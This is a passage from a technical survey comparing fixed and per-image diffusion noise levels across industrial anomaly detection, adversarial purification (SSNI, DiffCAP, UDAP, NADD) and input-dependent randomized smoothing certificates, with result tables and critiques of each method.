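Both 2024 papers compared their rules with fixed noise levels. Tebbe and Tayyub used VisA, a dataset of 12 kinds of products, and *GLAD* used MVTec AD. Pixel AUROC treats each pixel as a separate case. PRO (per-region overlap) averages the detected share of each defect region, so a small scratch counts as much as a large hole. All values are percentages.

| Method and dataset | Level | Image AUROC | Pixel AUROC | PRO |
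|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tebbe and Tayyub, VisA | 20 | 95.2 | 96.7 | 94.3 |
| | 40 | 94.7 | 96.6 | 94.1 |
| | 60 | 95.0 | 96.7 | 94.2 |
| | 80 | 95.4 | 96.7 | 94.0 |
| | per image | 96.0 | 97.9 | 94.1 |
| *GLAD*, MVTec AD | 350 | 98.8 | 97.6 | not given |
| | 550 | 98.8 | 98.1 | not given |
| | 750 | 98.7 | 98.5 | not given |
| | per image | 99.3 | 98.6 | not given |

On VisA, the per-image rule's clearest gain is 1.2 points of pixel AUROC. Tebbe and Tayyub attribute it to large defects, which contain most of the defective pixels. On PRO, which they call their main measure, a fixed level of 20 does slightly better than the per-image rule. Quadrupling the fixed level hardly changes any of the three measures.

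Leaving out the noise helped far more than adapting the level. With the fine-tuned features, leaving it out raised PRO on VisA from 83.8% to 94.1% and image AUROC from 90.8% to 96.0%. When Tebbe and Tayyub put back a fraction of the usual noise, performance declined as the fraction grew.

In the *GLAD* comparison, the per-image results come from the full method, but the results at 750 steps are identical to those of a version without the mask. Without the mask, the per-image rule had an image AUROC of 99.2% and a pixel AUROC of 98.3%. If the fixed levels also ran without it, the rule improved the detection of defective images by half a point but located defects slightly less well than 750 steps did. The rule also used a threshold tuned for each class, whereas each fixed level was applied to all 15 classes. A fairer test would tune one fixed level per class.

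Neither paper reports such a comparison on BTAD, a dataset of three industrial products. Tebbe and Tayyub's method reached a PRO of 83.2% on it, against 77.3% for the best competitor, but that compares whole systems and shows little about the rule. On VisA, the fixed-level DDAD detected defective images better than their method (AUROC of 98.9% against 96.0%) but had a lower PRO (92.7% against 94.1%).

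The preferred noise level can also depend on the evaluation metric. *TASTE* (2026) finds anomalous pixels from a diffusion model's score at one chosen step, without reconstructing the image. On MVTec AD, a higher step lowered AUROC and per-region overlap but raised average precision. Pixel average precision is the share of flagged pixels that belong to a defect, averaged over detection rates. It is stricter than pixel AUROC because defective pixels are rare.

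### Why a better level gains so little

Zhang (2026), in *SurvAD*, offers an explanation for these small gains. The analysis follows a defect through the denoising steps. Let a_k be the amount of the defect in the image at step k, relative to its original size, and ℓ_k the amount left in the denoiser's estimate of the clean image. A deterministic sampler, which adds no fresh noise between steps, then gives

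a_{k+1} = ρ_k · a_k + (1 − ρ_k) · ℓ_k,

where ρ_k is the next noise level divided by the current one. Each new state is a mixture of the old state and the denoiser's estimate. If the whole defect is present, ρ is 0.7 and the estimate keeps 40% of the defect, the next state contains 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 82% of it. Even an estimate with no trace of the defect would leave 70%.

The same equation applies to normal detail, such as wood grain. Zhang measured how much of a synthetic defect and of normal detail the denoiser keeps in DeCo-Diff, a diffusion detector from 2025. At its noisiest step, the denoiser kept 34% of the defect and 84% of the detail. At its last step, it kept 95% of the defect and 99% of the detail. Changing the number of steps or the starting noise usually raises or lowers both percentages together, so removing more of the defect usually removes more of the detail too.

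Going from five steps to one reduced the surviving share of synthetic defects from 58% to 34%. It also lowered pixel average precision by 21.8 points on carpet and 22.0 on leather, where detail matters most, but raised it by 3.1 on metal grids. Zhang then picked the best number of steps for each class using the true defect masks, which no operator would have. This raised average precision over all classes only from 76.8% to 77.4%.

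This suggests that much of the remaining error can't be removed by choosing a better path. It is not an upper limit for the rules of 2024, because Zhang varied the number of steps for each class, not the noise level for each image, so a scratched bottle and a broken one would still get the same setting. *GLAD* provides similar evidence. When Zhang started its sampler at step 650, only about 23% of a synthetic defect remained, far less than in DeCo-Diff, yet DeCo-Diff locates defects much more precisely. The two detectors differ in other ways, so the share of the defect that remains can't explain the whole difference in precision.

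Varying the strength within an image had more potential but depended on knowing where the defect was. Zhang regenerated only the defective area from heavy noise. With the true masks, average precision rose by 1.8 points overall, but it rose by 20.1 on transistors and fell by 9.7 on bottles. With the detector's own estimated masks, average precision fell to 72.7% at best, because the masks missed defects that had survived reconstruction. A rule that sets the strength from the detector's own output can miss the same defects.

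### Results since 2024

The strongest recent detectors don't set a noise level for each image. SurvAD, Zhang's method, keeps DeCo-Diff's five steps but fine-tunes the denoiser on starting points like those used at inspection. It also adds a small network that compares the input with the reconstruction and raises the scores of suspicious pixels. Dinomaly reconstructs features without diffusion, and CostFilter-AD is an add-on that refines Dinomaly's comparison. The table's figures, again in per cent, are for one model covering all classes of a dataset. This is harder than training one model per class, so the results for *GLAD* are lower than those above.

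| Detector | MVTec AD, image AUROC | MVTec AD, pixel average precision | VisA, image AUROC | VisA, pixel average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GLAD* (2024) | 97.5 | 60.8 | 91.8 | 35.6 |
| InvAD (Sakai and colleagues) | 99.0 | 46.5 | 96.9 | 39.2 |
| DeCo-Diff, five steps | 99.2 | 76.8 | 96.1 | 57.5 |
| Dinomaly with CostFilter-AD | 99.7 | 75.6 | 98.8 | 59.9 |
| SurvAD (Zhang) | 99.2 | 80.7 | 96.1 | 60.0 |

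InvAD avoids choosing a noise level because it doesn't reconstruct the image. It runs the diffusion process from the image to the noisiest step, using the noise that the model predicts instead of random noise. A defect-free image should end up looking like ordinary Gaussian noise, and the length of the feature vector at each location shows how far that part deviates. InvAD takes three network evaluations and processes 88 images a second, while *GLAD* takes 750 evaluations and processes one image every five seconds. InvAD is good at identifying defective images but much less precise than DeCo-Diff at locating the defect. *One-Step Diffusion with Inverse Residual Fields for Unsupervised Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2026) already lists inversion and reconstruction as the two main approaches to detection with diffusion models.

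*OpenMAP-HIE* (2026), which looks for lesions in the brains of newborns, adds up evidence from many noise levels, so no single level has to suit every lesion.

*Synomaly Noise and Multi-Stage Diffusion* (2024) adapts to each medical image by varying the number of short noising and denoising cycles, each with a fixed strength. It repeats the cycle until the relative change in the anomaly mask falls below 0.01. The operator does not have to choose the number of cycles in advance, but still sets the cycle length and stopping threshold by hand.

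A detector called DTE comes close to providing a rule for choosing the noise level. *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching* (2025) describes DTE as training a network on noised normal data to predict which diffusion step an input resembles, then using the prediction as its anomaly score. A diffusion step already specifies a noise level, so a reconstruction detector could use the prediction without bins or a conversion scale. But the predicted step may not add the right amount of noise to hide a defect. For example, a missing component can leave a smooth, clean surface that doesn't look noisy, so the predicted step could be too low.

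## Setting the noise level for removing adversarial perturbations

Like reconstruction, purification adds noise to an image and removes it again, but a classifier then labels the result. Small changes to normal detail are therefore harmless as long as the classifier still labels the object correctly.

DiffPure, the method of Nie and colleagues, uses one noise level for each combination of dataset and attack type. On CIFAR-10, it uses t = 100 for attacks that change each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels and t = 75 for attacks whose perturbation has a total length (L2 norm) of at most 0.5. On ImageNet, it uses t = 150 for attacks that change each pixel by up to 4 brightness levels. On the standard schedule, these settings add noise with standard deviations of about 41, 31 and 59 brightness levels, respectively. To choose between 75 and 100 on CIFAR-10, an operator would need to know which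 kind of attack to expect.

### How SSNI sets the level

Sun and colleagues presented SSNI at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. It keeps DiffPure's diffusion model and classifier but computes a separate noise level t(x) for each image. The typicality estimate, n, is the length of the expected perturbation score over noise steps up to 20. Sun and colleagues compare each image's n with the values for 5,000 clean training images.

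They propose two strength rules. The linear one is

t(x) = t* · (n − n_min)/(n_max − n_min) + b,

where t* is the shared level that DiffPure would use, and n_min and n_max are the smallest and largest norms among the reference images and the new image. The fraction always lies between 0 and 1, so the level lies between b and t* + b.

This rule is sensitive to outliers among the reference images. If the reference norms run from 50 to 150, t* is 100 and b is 0, an image with a norm of 120 gets a level of 70. Adding one reference image with a norm of 250 lowers that level to 35.

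The second rule uses a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

t(x) = (t* + b) / (1 + exp(−(n − μ)/τ)).

Here μ is the average norm of the reference images, which one odd image among 5,000 hardly moves, and τ sets how gradually the level rises. With t* = 100, b = 0 and τ = 20, the value Sun and colleagues chose, the rule gives these levels:

| Norm n | Level t(x) | Noise, in brightness levels |
|---|---|---|
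| μ − 40 | 12 | 6 |
| μ − 20 | 27 | 13 |
| μ | 50 | 22 |
| μ + 20 | 73 | 31 |
| μ + 40 | 88 | 36 |

At the lowest setting in the table, the noise is weaker than an attack that changes pixels by 8 brightness levels. The defence therefore depends on attacked images having high norms.

A positive b lets some images get more noise than the shared level t*. With b = 0, no image can get more than t*, which may be too little for the strongest perturbations. With b = 20, the maximum rises to 120 steps, and an image gets more than 100 if its norm is at least 32 above μ. But b also raises the level for the other images. An image with an average norm gets 60 steps instead of 50, and under the linear rule every image gets the full 20 extra steps.

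With b = 0, an average clean image gets half the shared noise level. Some of SSNI's gain on clean images may therefore come from using less noise overall, which could also be done by lowering the shared level.

### The attacks in the SSNI experiments

Sun and colleagues tested SSNI on a fixed set of 512 randomly chosen images with three purifiers: DiffPure; GDMP, which repeats shorter rounds of noising and denoising; and GNS, a method from Lee and Kim's *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) that raises the noise from round to round. Without SSNI, each purifier uses the same noise levels for every image.

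The attacks are white-box and adaptive, meaning the attacker knows the classifier, the purifier and the strength rule. The main one combines PGD with expectation over transformation (EOT). At each step, it averages the gradient over 20 runs of the random purifier, so the perturbation works for most noise draws. The attack takes 200 steps on CIFAR-10 and 20 on ImageNet. Because gradients through the full denoising process take too much memory, the attacker computes them through a version with fewer, longer denoising steps.

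The attack recomputes t(x) before every step, so it always uses the noise level that SSNI would assign to the current image. But its loss is based only on misclassification and has no term for lowering the score norm. An attacker who could move an image's norm from μ + 40 to μ − 40 would cut its noise level from 88 to 12. The attack could produce such a perturbation by chance, but a stronger test would optimize for one directly, especially since earlier work found that joint attacks on the purifier and classifier can escape detection by the score norm.

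### What SSNI gained

The table shows results for the sigmoid rule as percentages, with standard deviations over three runs. The CIFAR-10 classifier is a WideResNet-28-10, attacked with a budget of 8 brightness levels, and the ImageNet classifier is a ResNet-50, attacked with a budget of 4.

| Dataset and purifier | Clean, fixed level | Clean, SSNI | Robust, fixed level | Robust, SSNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
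| CIFAR-10, DiffPure | 89.71 ± 0.72 | 93.29 ± 0.37 | 47.98 ± 0.64 | 48.63 ± 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10, GDMP | 92.45 ± 0.64 | 94.08 ± 0.33 | 36.72 ± 1.05 | 40.95 ± 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10, GNS | 90.10 ± 0.18 | 93.55 ± 0.55 | 56.05 ± 1.11 | 56.45 ± 0.28 |
| ImageNet, DiffPure | 68.23 ± 0.92 | 70.25 ± 0.56 | 30.34 ± 0.72 | 33.66 ± 1.04 |
| ImageNet, GDMP | 74.22 ± 0.12 | 75.07 ± 0.18 | 0.39 ± 0.03 | 5.21 ± 0.24 |
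| ImageNet, GNS | 70.18 ± 0.60 | 72.69 ± 0.80 | 42.45 ± 0.92 | 43.48 ± 0.25 |

For all six gains in clean accuracy, the two ranges of one standard deviation don't overlap. The same is true of the gains in robust accuracy for GDMP on both datasets and for DiffPure on ImageNet, but not of the other three. DiffPure's robust gain on CIFAR-10 is about three of the 512 images, while its clean gain is about 18. The reported standard deviations also understate the uncertainty, since all three runs use the same images.

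The pattern was the same with a larger CIFAR-10 classifier, where only GDMP had a clear gain in robust accuracy. When the attack instead limited the total length of the perturbation to 0.5, none of the six changes in robust accuracy exceeded the spread. Robust accuracy fell slightly in two cases, by 0.06 points for DiffPure with the smaller classifier and by 0.39 points for GDMP with the larger one. The largest drop for the sigmoid rule was 1.10 points, also within the spread, for GNS under an attack that needs less compute and calculates gradients as if purification left the image unchanged.

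The best evidence that SSNI improves robustness comes from three further attacks on CIFAR-10, including AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. SSNI raised robust accuracy by 0.2 to 2.4 points in all nine combinations of attack and purifier, and seven of the gains exceeded the spread.

GDMP may gain the most because its fixed noise levels are so low. It uses 36 noising steps per round against PGD on CIFAR-10 and a single round of 45 steps on ImageNet, where it stopped almost none of the attacks. The sigmoid rule can give an image more than 45 steps only if b is above zero. Some of GDMP's extra robustness may therefore come from a higher maximum, which an operator could get by raising the fixed level. But clean accuracy also rose, which would be unlikely if every image got more noise.

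The linear rule did worse than the sigmoid. It raised clean accuracy about as much, to 92.97% for DiffPure on CIFAR-10, but robust accuracy under the main attack fell for all three purifiers and both classifiers. The largest drop was from 56.97% to 52.86%, for GNS with the larger classifier. The linear rule gives an image whose norm is near the middle of the reference range only about half of t*, and many attacked images may fall there.

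Accuracy also depends on how typicality is estimated. When the sigmoid rule used the score norm at a single noise level, it still raised DiffPure's clean accuracy to 92.84%, but robust accuracy was 47.20%, slightly below the 47.98% with the fixed level. GDMP's robust accuracy was 34.24%, compared with 36.72% with the fixed level and 40.95% with the expected perturbation score.

SSNI adds about the same number of seconds to every purifier's running time, so the percentage increase is smaller for slower purifiers. On ImageNet, the increase is 60% for DiffPure and 16% for GNS, which takes 35 seconds per image without SSNI.

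### Less noise or better-placed noise

Several results suggest that much of the gain in clean accuracy comes from using less noise. Both rules produced the gain, although they distribute the noise differently, and clean accuracy hardly changed when Sun and colleagues varied τ. A larger τ flattens the sigmoid and moves every image's noise level closer to half of t* + b, which is close to using a lower fixed level. When Nie and colleagues lowered the shared level from 100 to 75, clean accuracy rose by two points, so a level near 50 might account for most of SSNI's 3.58-point gain.

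But a lower fixed level should also weaken the defence. The same change reduced robust accuracy by four points in Nie and colleagues' results, while DiffPure with SSNI lost none on CIFAR-10. SSNI therefore probably gives attacked images more noise than clean ones, as intended. Some support comes from another classifier, a Swin Transformer, on which SSNI changed DiffPure's clean accuracy by only 0.2 points but raised its robust accuracy from 37.11% to 39.65%.

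Comparing SSNI with DiffPure at a fixed noise level equal to SSNI's average, under the same attack, would distinguish between the two explanations. Sun and colleagues instead take t* from Nie and colleagues, who chose it using different attacks. Retuning t* against PGD with EOT would give a fairer baseline and might reduce or remove SSNI's advantage.

The constants in SSNI also affect the results. In a CIFAR-10 test of the sigmoid rule, raising b from 0 to 30 increased robust accuracy from 55.27% to 59.18% and lowered clean accuracy from 94.34% to 92.97%. The robust gain is six times the one SSNI gave DiffPure in the main experiment, but the two can't be compared directly because Sun and colleagues don't name the purifier used in this test and its figures match none of the main results. They also don't describe a separate set of images for choosing τ and b. If they used the 512 test images,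 the reported gains are somewhat too high.

SSNI also required a new sampler, the procedure that removes the noise, because DiffPure's original sampler can't start from a different noise level for each image in a batch. Sun and colleagues used one that can, and the replacement had little effect on DiffPure. A third sampler, DDIM, which adds no fresh noise while denoising, raised clean accuracy from 89.71% to 91.54% but lowered robust accuracy from 47.98% to 37.50%. In this setting, the choice of sampler affected robustness far more than whether noise levels were fixed or set per image.

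The case for linking score norm to noise level is mostly empirical. An appendix offers a proof that the norm changes by a minimum amount between distant noise levels, but the last step uses an upper bound where it needs a lower one. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this analysis ignores how Gaussian and adversarial noise interact and does not formally motivate the method. The main evidence is that the norm grows with the attack budget on one batch of CIFAR-10 images, which doesn't show which noise level would be best for each image.

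### DiffCAP: stopping when the embedding settles

A purifier can also search for the right noise level while it adds the noise. *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces DiffCAP, which does this to protect vision-language models. These models caption images or answer questions about them. They first turn the image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content.

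DiffCAP adds noise in small steps and computes the embedding φ after each one. It stops when

cos(φ(x_t), φ(x_{t+1})) ≥ threshold,

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. A diffusion model then denoises the image from the level reached. The idea is that an attack puts the image in a fragile position, so a little noise shifts the embedding a lot. Once the noise has drowned the attack, further noise should make less difference.

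The method keeps the image from just before the last noise step. An image that passes the first comparison therefore gets no noise, although the denoiser still processes it. Each step of the search requires one pass through the image encoder, and denoising begins only after the search ends. Stopping at a low noise level also shortens the denoising.

Fu and colleagues choose DiffCAP's threshold using pairs of clean and attacked images. They add noise to both images in each pair step by step and measure the similarity between successive embeddings. At the step where the similarities for clean and attacked images appear to follow the same distribution, they set the threshold to the average similarity for the clean images. Because the threshold depends on the attacks in these pairs, a different attack might need more noise than DiffCAP adds with that threshold. SSNI needs only clean images for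 its reference set.

Fu and colleagues support the idea with a theorem based on randomized smoothing. Suppose that a classifier, given noisy copies of the clean image, picks the right class with a probability of at least p₁ and any other class with at most p₂. An attack of length ‖δ‖ then can't change the most likely class once the noise, measured relative to the image, has a standard deviation of at least

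σ = 2‖δ‖ / (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on a standard normal curve. With p₁ = 0.8 and p₂ = 0.1, the denominator is about 2.12. An attack of length 0.15, on the diffusion model's pixel scale, needs a σ of 0.14, which the standard schedule reaches at about step 40. An attack of length 0.3 needs 0.28, or about step 83. Doubling the attack thus roughly doubles the required level, which is a clear reason to prefer a per-image level over a fixed one.

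However, the theorem assumes that p₁ exceeds p₂ at every noise level up to the last. On the standard schedule, the noise at the last step is more than 150 times as strong as the image, so the classifier's output can hardly depend on the image, and the assumption can't hold there for images of different classes. The argument still works over a range of moderate noise, but the noise level then also needs an upper limit.

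A second theorem limits how much the embedding can change in one step, and the limit shrinks as the noise grows. On the standard schedule it shrinks by only about 10% between steps 50 and 200, so it is little help in predicting where the embedding will settle, and the stopping rule has to be judged by experiment. Fu and colleagues tested the rule on three vision-language models and six datasets. They report consistent gains over other defences in captioning and question answering, and competitive results in classification.

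DiffCAP's stopping rule measures how the protected model reacts to noise, so it has the same weakness as the consistency checks that Kalita and Singh studied. An attacker could look for a perturbation that produces a wrong but stable embedding, which would make DiffCAP stop early.

### Stopping when an image reconstructs well

Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Purification with DDIM Metric Loss for Stable Diffusion*, adjust how long a purifier works on each image instead of how much noise it adds. Users can fine-tune Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text, on a few photographs of a person to generate new pictures of them. The method, UDAP, protects this fine-tuning from hidden perturbations in the photographs, which can spoil the result. Some people add such perturbations on purpose to prevent others from imitating their face or paintings, and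 a purifier of this kind also removes that protection.

UDAP uses DDIM's deterministic process to carry an image partway towards noise and back again. The DDIM loss is the squared difference between the input and the result. In one comparison, the loss was 0.004 for clean images and between 0.034 and 0.669 for images with three kinds of perturbation. UDAP reduces the loss by taking repeated gradient steps on the compressed version of the image. It stops when the loss is at or below a threshold, or after 100 rounds.

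The default threshold is 0.004, the average loss of 1,000 clean ImageNet images. Many clean images must have a loss above the average, so UDAP will change them too, though it usually stops soon. Purifying clean photographs did little harm. The identity score, which measures how closely generated faces match the real person, was 0.62 with purification and 0.63 without it.

Zheng and colleagues compared thresholds against fixed numbers of rounds on photographs of 50 people, half of them attacked. A higher identity score is better.

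| Stopping rule | Identity score | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of 0.002 | 0.66 | 18 |
| Loss of 0.003 | 0.66 | 7 |
| Loss of 0.004 (default) | 0.63 | 3 |
| Loss of 0.005 | 0.28 | 2 |
| Always 50 rounds | 0.22 | 8 |
| Always 100 rounds | 0.68 | 15 |

The default takes a fifth of the time of 100 rounds and lowers the identity score by 0.05. This is stronger evidence for a per-image rule than SSNI provides, because the comparison includes two fixed settings and the rule clearly beats the 50-round setting, which is slower and scores much worse. The benefit is mainly speed, however, since using 100 rounds for every image still gave the best score.

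The score is sensitive to the threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.004 to 0.005 saved one second but cut the score by more than half. Stopping too early may even be worse than not purifying at all. In another test, fine-tuning on unpurified photographs, all of them attacked, gave a score of 0.40, compared with 0.22 after 50 rounds on the half-attacked set. This comparison is rough because the two tests used different sets of photographs.

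UDAP also helped against two attacks built to survive purification. Against one of them, MetaCloak, UDAP raised the identity score from 0.03 to 0.53, while DiffPure raised it to 0.31. Neither attack targeted the DDIM loss. An attacker who did could try to make a perturbed photograph reconstruct well, so that UDAP would stop immediately.

### NADD: more noise for every image

Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, keep a fixed level but raise it far above DiffPure's. In their tests of different levels on CIFAR-10, the best starting noise had a standard deviation of 16, compared with an equivalent of about 0.34 for DiffPure at step 100. An ordinary diffusion model could not recover the original picture from so much noise. NADD therefore pulls the image back towards the input at each denoising step:

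new image = (1 − w) · (denoiser's result) + w · (input + random offset).

The weight w shrinks as the noise level falls. The offset points in a random direction and has a length between two fixed limits, so the target lies in a ring around the input. Nguyen and colleagues want the result to be close enough to the input to keep the object but far enough not to restore the attack.

The correction has to stop before denoising ends. Keeping it on to the end reduced robust accuracy to nearly zero, because the process rebuilt the perturbation along with the image. Switching it off at a noise level of about 0.4 to 0.6 worked much better. From that point, the denoiser runs without correction from the input, starting at a noise level not far above DiffPure's. The initial noise level of 16 therefore exaggerates the difference between the methods, and the switching point serves much the same purpose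 as DiffPure's t.

Raising the starting noise up to 16 increased robust accuracy and barely changed clean accuracy. The best switching point was 0.585 for attacks that limit the change to each pixel and 0.434 for attacks that limit the total length of the change, so NADD still relies on a constant that suits one attack better than another.

The table combines results from two papers for the same classifier, a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, under PGD with EOT and a budget of 8 brightness levels. Nguyen and colleagues used 200 attack steps and measured robust accuracy on 512 test images.

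| Purifier | Noise level | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | fixed | 89.71 | 47.98 | Sun and colleagues |
| DiffPure with SSNI | per image | 93.29 | 48.63 | Sun and colleagues |
| GNS | fixed | 90.10 | 56.05 | Sun and colleagues |
| GNS with SSNI | per image | 93.55 | 56.45 | Sun and colleagues |
| NADD | fixed | 90.22 | 59.52 | Nguyen and colleagues |

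NADD has the highest robust accuracy, and SSNI has the highest clean accuracy. The papers used different diffusion models and gradient computations, so small differences between their results mean little. But the gap of almost 11 points in robust accuracy between NADD and DiffPure with SSNI suggests that a better purifier can add more robustness than setting the noise level per image for an existing one.

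NADD is also faster than DiffPure, taking 1.08 seconds per ImageNet image on an H100 GPU compared with 4.13, because its diffusion model needs fewer steps. Under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 4 brightness levels, it classified 44.23% of attacked ImageNet images correctly, compared with 38.71% for DiffPure and 42.15% for GNS. Its accuracy on unattacked images was 76.23%, about five percentage points higher than that of DiffPure and GNS.

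Nguyen and colleagues leave it to later work to test attacks tailored to their correction step and noise levels that adapt to the input. Adapting the noise would be harder than in DiffPure because an estimate like SSNI's could set the starting noise, the switching point or the size of the ring. Nguyen and colleagues' results suggest that the switching point would matter most.

### Noise that varies within an image

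The methods above set one strength for a whole image. *MANI-Pure* (2025) argues that uniform noise does not account for how an adversarial perturbation is spread over spatial frequencies. Low frequencies form broad shapes and smooth shading, and high frequencies form edges and fine texture. The method adds more noise where the image's frequency content is most vulnerable, and also purifies the image in the frequency domain. Divide-and-Conquer (Pei et al., 2025) likewise combines different kinds of noise.

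Suppose, for illustration, that an attack has a strength of 0.1 in the low frequencies and 1 in the high ones, and that hiding it takes noise three times as strong. The low frequencies then need noise of 0.3 and the high ones need 3. Uniform noise has to be 3 everywhere, which is ten times what the low frequencies need. SSNI changes the noise level from image to image, but it doesn't remove this excess because it also spreads its noise evenly over all frequencies.

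*MANI-Pure* describes SSNI and DiffCAP as largely fixed or heuristic. That is fair to the extent that both depend on constants chosen in advance, and Sun and colleagues concede that their two rules may not be the best. But a frequency rule determines where the noise goes, while SSNI determines how much to add, so a purifier could use both. The score norm may even be better suited to this combination, because it is most sensitive to fine detail, where the extra noise would go.

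## Setting the noise level when robustness must be certified

A purifier's robust accuracy holds only for the attacks researchers have tried. Randomized smoothing guarantees robustness to every perturbation below the certified radius, but its proof assumes one σ for all inputs, so a rule that varies σ by input needs a new proof.

### The certified radius

Let p be the probability that a noisy copy of the input gets the winning label. If p is above one half, the certified radius is

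R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ again converts a probability into the matching point on a standard normal curve. If 99% of the copies agree, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33, which gives a radius of 1.16 at σ = 0.5 and 0.58 at σ = 0.25.

An operator can only estimate p from a limited number of copies, so the method uses a cautious lower bound on p. Even if 10,000 copies all agree, the operator can claim with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 99.93%. This limits the radius to about 3.2σ, however clear the image is.

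Two invented inputs show why no single σ suits both. The first lies in the middle of a strip 1.0 wide that belongs to its class, with another class on both sides. The second lies 3.0 away from a single flat boundary. With 10,000 copies, their certified radii are roughly:

| σ | Input in the strip | Input far from the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 1.60 |
| 1.0 | none, misclassified | 2.8 |

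At σ = 1.0, only 38% of the first input's copies stay inside the strip, so the surrounding class wins the vote. Heavy noise does not hurt the second input, but light noise limits its radius to 3.2σ.

Raising the noise level σ can let a classifier certify larger radii, but it can also lower accuracy. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) smoothed one CIFAR-10 classifier at several noise levels. At σ = 0.25, it classified 86.6% of images correctly but certified none at a radius of 1.0. At σ = 1.0, it certified 19.3% of images at that radius, but its accuracy fell to 48.0%. The σ that gave the largest certified radius varied widely from image to image.

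More noise also hurts some classes more than others. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) cite measurements by Mohapatra and colleagues in which raising σ from 0.12 to 1 cut accuracy on cats from 67% to 22%, while accuracy on ships was still 68%. Smoothing shrinks a class's region when other classes surround it. Much of the lost accuracy comes from abstentions, which occur when no label reliably gets more than half the votes. When Súkeník and colleagues repeated Cohen and colleagues' evaluation, the same increase in σ raised the abstention rate from 3.8% to 29% and the share of wrong answers from 14.8% to 23.8%.

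### Choosing the σ with the largest radius

An obvious remedy is to search for the σ that gives each input the largest certified radius, as Alfarra and colleagues did in *Data Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2020). Their method starts from an initial σ, estimates the radius from noisy copies of the input, and adjusts σ by gradient steps to increase the estimate. It then computes the certificate with the standard formula.

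However, the formula no longer applies. Suppose the search assigns a σ of 0.5 to an image and a σ of 0.4 to a slightly altered copy. The certificate guarantees that the copy would keep its label if the system also classified it using 0.5. But the system classifies it using 0.4, so the guarantee does not cover that prediction.

Súkeník and colleagues give a counterexample in two dimensions. A classifier assigns class 1 inside a circle of radius 1 around the origin and class 0 everywhere else. At the point (50, 0) with σ = 20, only about one noisy copy in 18,000 lands in the circle, so the formula certifies class 0 within a radius of about 77, which includes the origin. The search would raise σ further, because the radius keeps growing. But at the origin, a search that starts from σ = 0.25 lowers σ, nearly all the noisy copies stay in the circle, and the system returns class 1, which makes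 the certificate false.

The search can also choose a σ that gives the wrong label a large radius, because it doesn't use the true label. If it starts at the origin with a σ large enough that class 0 is predicted, it keeps raising σ and certifies that wrong label at larger and larger radii.

Alfarra and colleagues acknowledged the invalid certificates in a later version and added a memory that stores the certified ball around every input the system has classified. A new input that falls inside a stored ball gets that ball's label. For any other new input, the system shrinks the certified radius until the new ball overlaps none of the stored ones. This prevents contradictions within one session, but it makes the answers depend on the order in which inputs arrive, which an attacker could exploit. Two phones with the same classifier could also give conflicting answers unless they shared their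 memories.

Súkeník and colleagues have a more basic objection. Once the memory enforces the guarantee, the guarantee no longer depends on the radius formula. CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images are so far apart that a system could give each one a radius of 4 or 5, probably without any overlaps. Such radii would carry no information about the classifier. Súkeník and colleagues were promoting a competing method, but this objection doesn't depend on that method's merits.

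### How fast σ may change

Súkeník and colleagues instead extend the proof to a σ that varies with the input. They consider an input with noise level σ₀, a neighbour with noise level σ₁, and the worst possible classifier. The vote gives only p, so the certificate must hold for every classifier that would produce the same p.

The worst case arises because high-dimensional Gaussian noise lies in a thin shell. In CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, the squared length of the noise, in units of the original σ², averages 3,072 with a standard deviation of √6,144, or about 78. Raising σ by 1% increases that average by 62, or 0.8 standard deviations, and raising it by 5% increases the average by 315, or 4 standard deviations. A small change in σ can therefore move the whole shell to a distance where almost none of the earlier noise fell.

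A classifier could give the right label except when the noise vector is unusually short. If the cutoff is about 3 standard deviations below the average length, 99.9% of noisy copies get the right label. Reducing σ by 5% lowers the average length by 3.8 standard deviations, which puts about four in five copies below the cutoff, so the vote returns the wrong label even though the image has not changed. A trained network is unlikely to behave this way, but voting does not rule it out.

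The theorem makes this precise. For N numbers per input and σ₁ < σ₀, the neighbour cannot be certified if

log(σ₁²/σ₀²) + 1 − σ₁²/σ₀² < 2 · log(1 − p)/N.

A similar condition applies when σ₁ is larger. The distance between the two inputs does not appear, so the limit applies even to the closest neighbours. These are the smallest ratios σ₁/σ₀ that it allows:

| Images | N | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 |
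|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.946 | 0.924 | 0.908 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.973 | 0.961 | 0.953 |
| ImageNet | 196,608 | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.994 |

A CIFAR-10 image with p = 0.999 has a radius of 1.55 at a constant σ of 0.5. With a varying σ, it can have a radius of 1 only if every image within that distance has a σ of at least 0.477. Meeting this condition does not guarantee a radius of 1, because the permitted difference in σ shrinks as the distance grows.

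A rule can satisfy such limits if it changes slowly. Súkeník and colleagues require that

|log σ(x₀) − log σ(x₁)| ≤ r · ‖x₀ − x₁‖

for a small constant r. At distance R, the neighbour's σ then lies between σ₀ · e^(−rR) and σ₀ · e^(rR). The certified radius is the largest R up to which both extremes pass the test, and no value in between can be worse. With r = 0.01, σ can change by about 1% over a distance of 1.

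They also prove that the radius at an input is never larger than the constant-σ formula gives for the same σ₀ and p. Varying σ therefore helps only if the rule picks a better σ₀ for the input than the shared level.

### A rule based on distance to the training images

The rule that Súkeník and colleagues tested sets σ from a typicality estimate, the mean distance d₂₀(x) to the 20 nearest training images, measured directly between pixels:

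σ(x) = σ_b · exp(r · (d₂₀(x) − m)).

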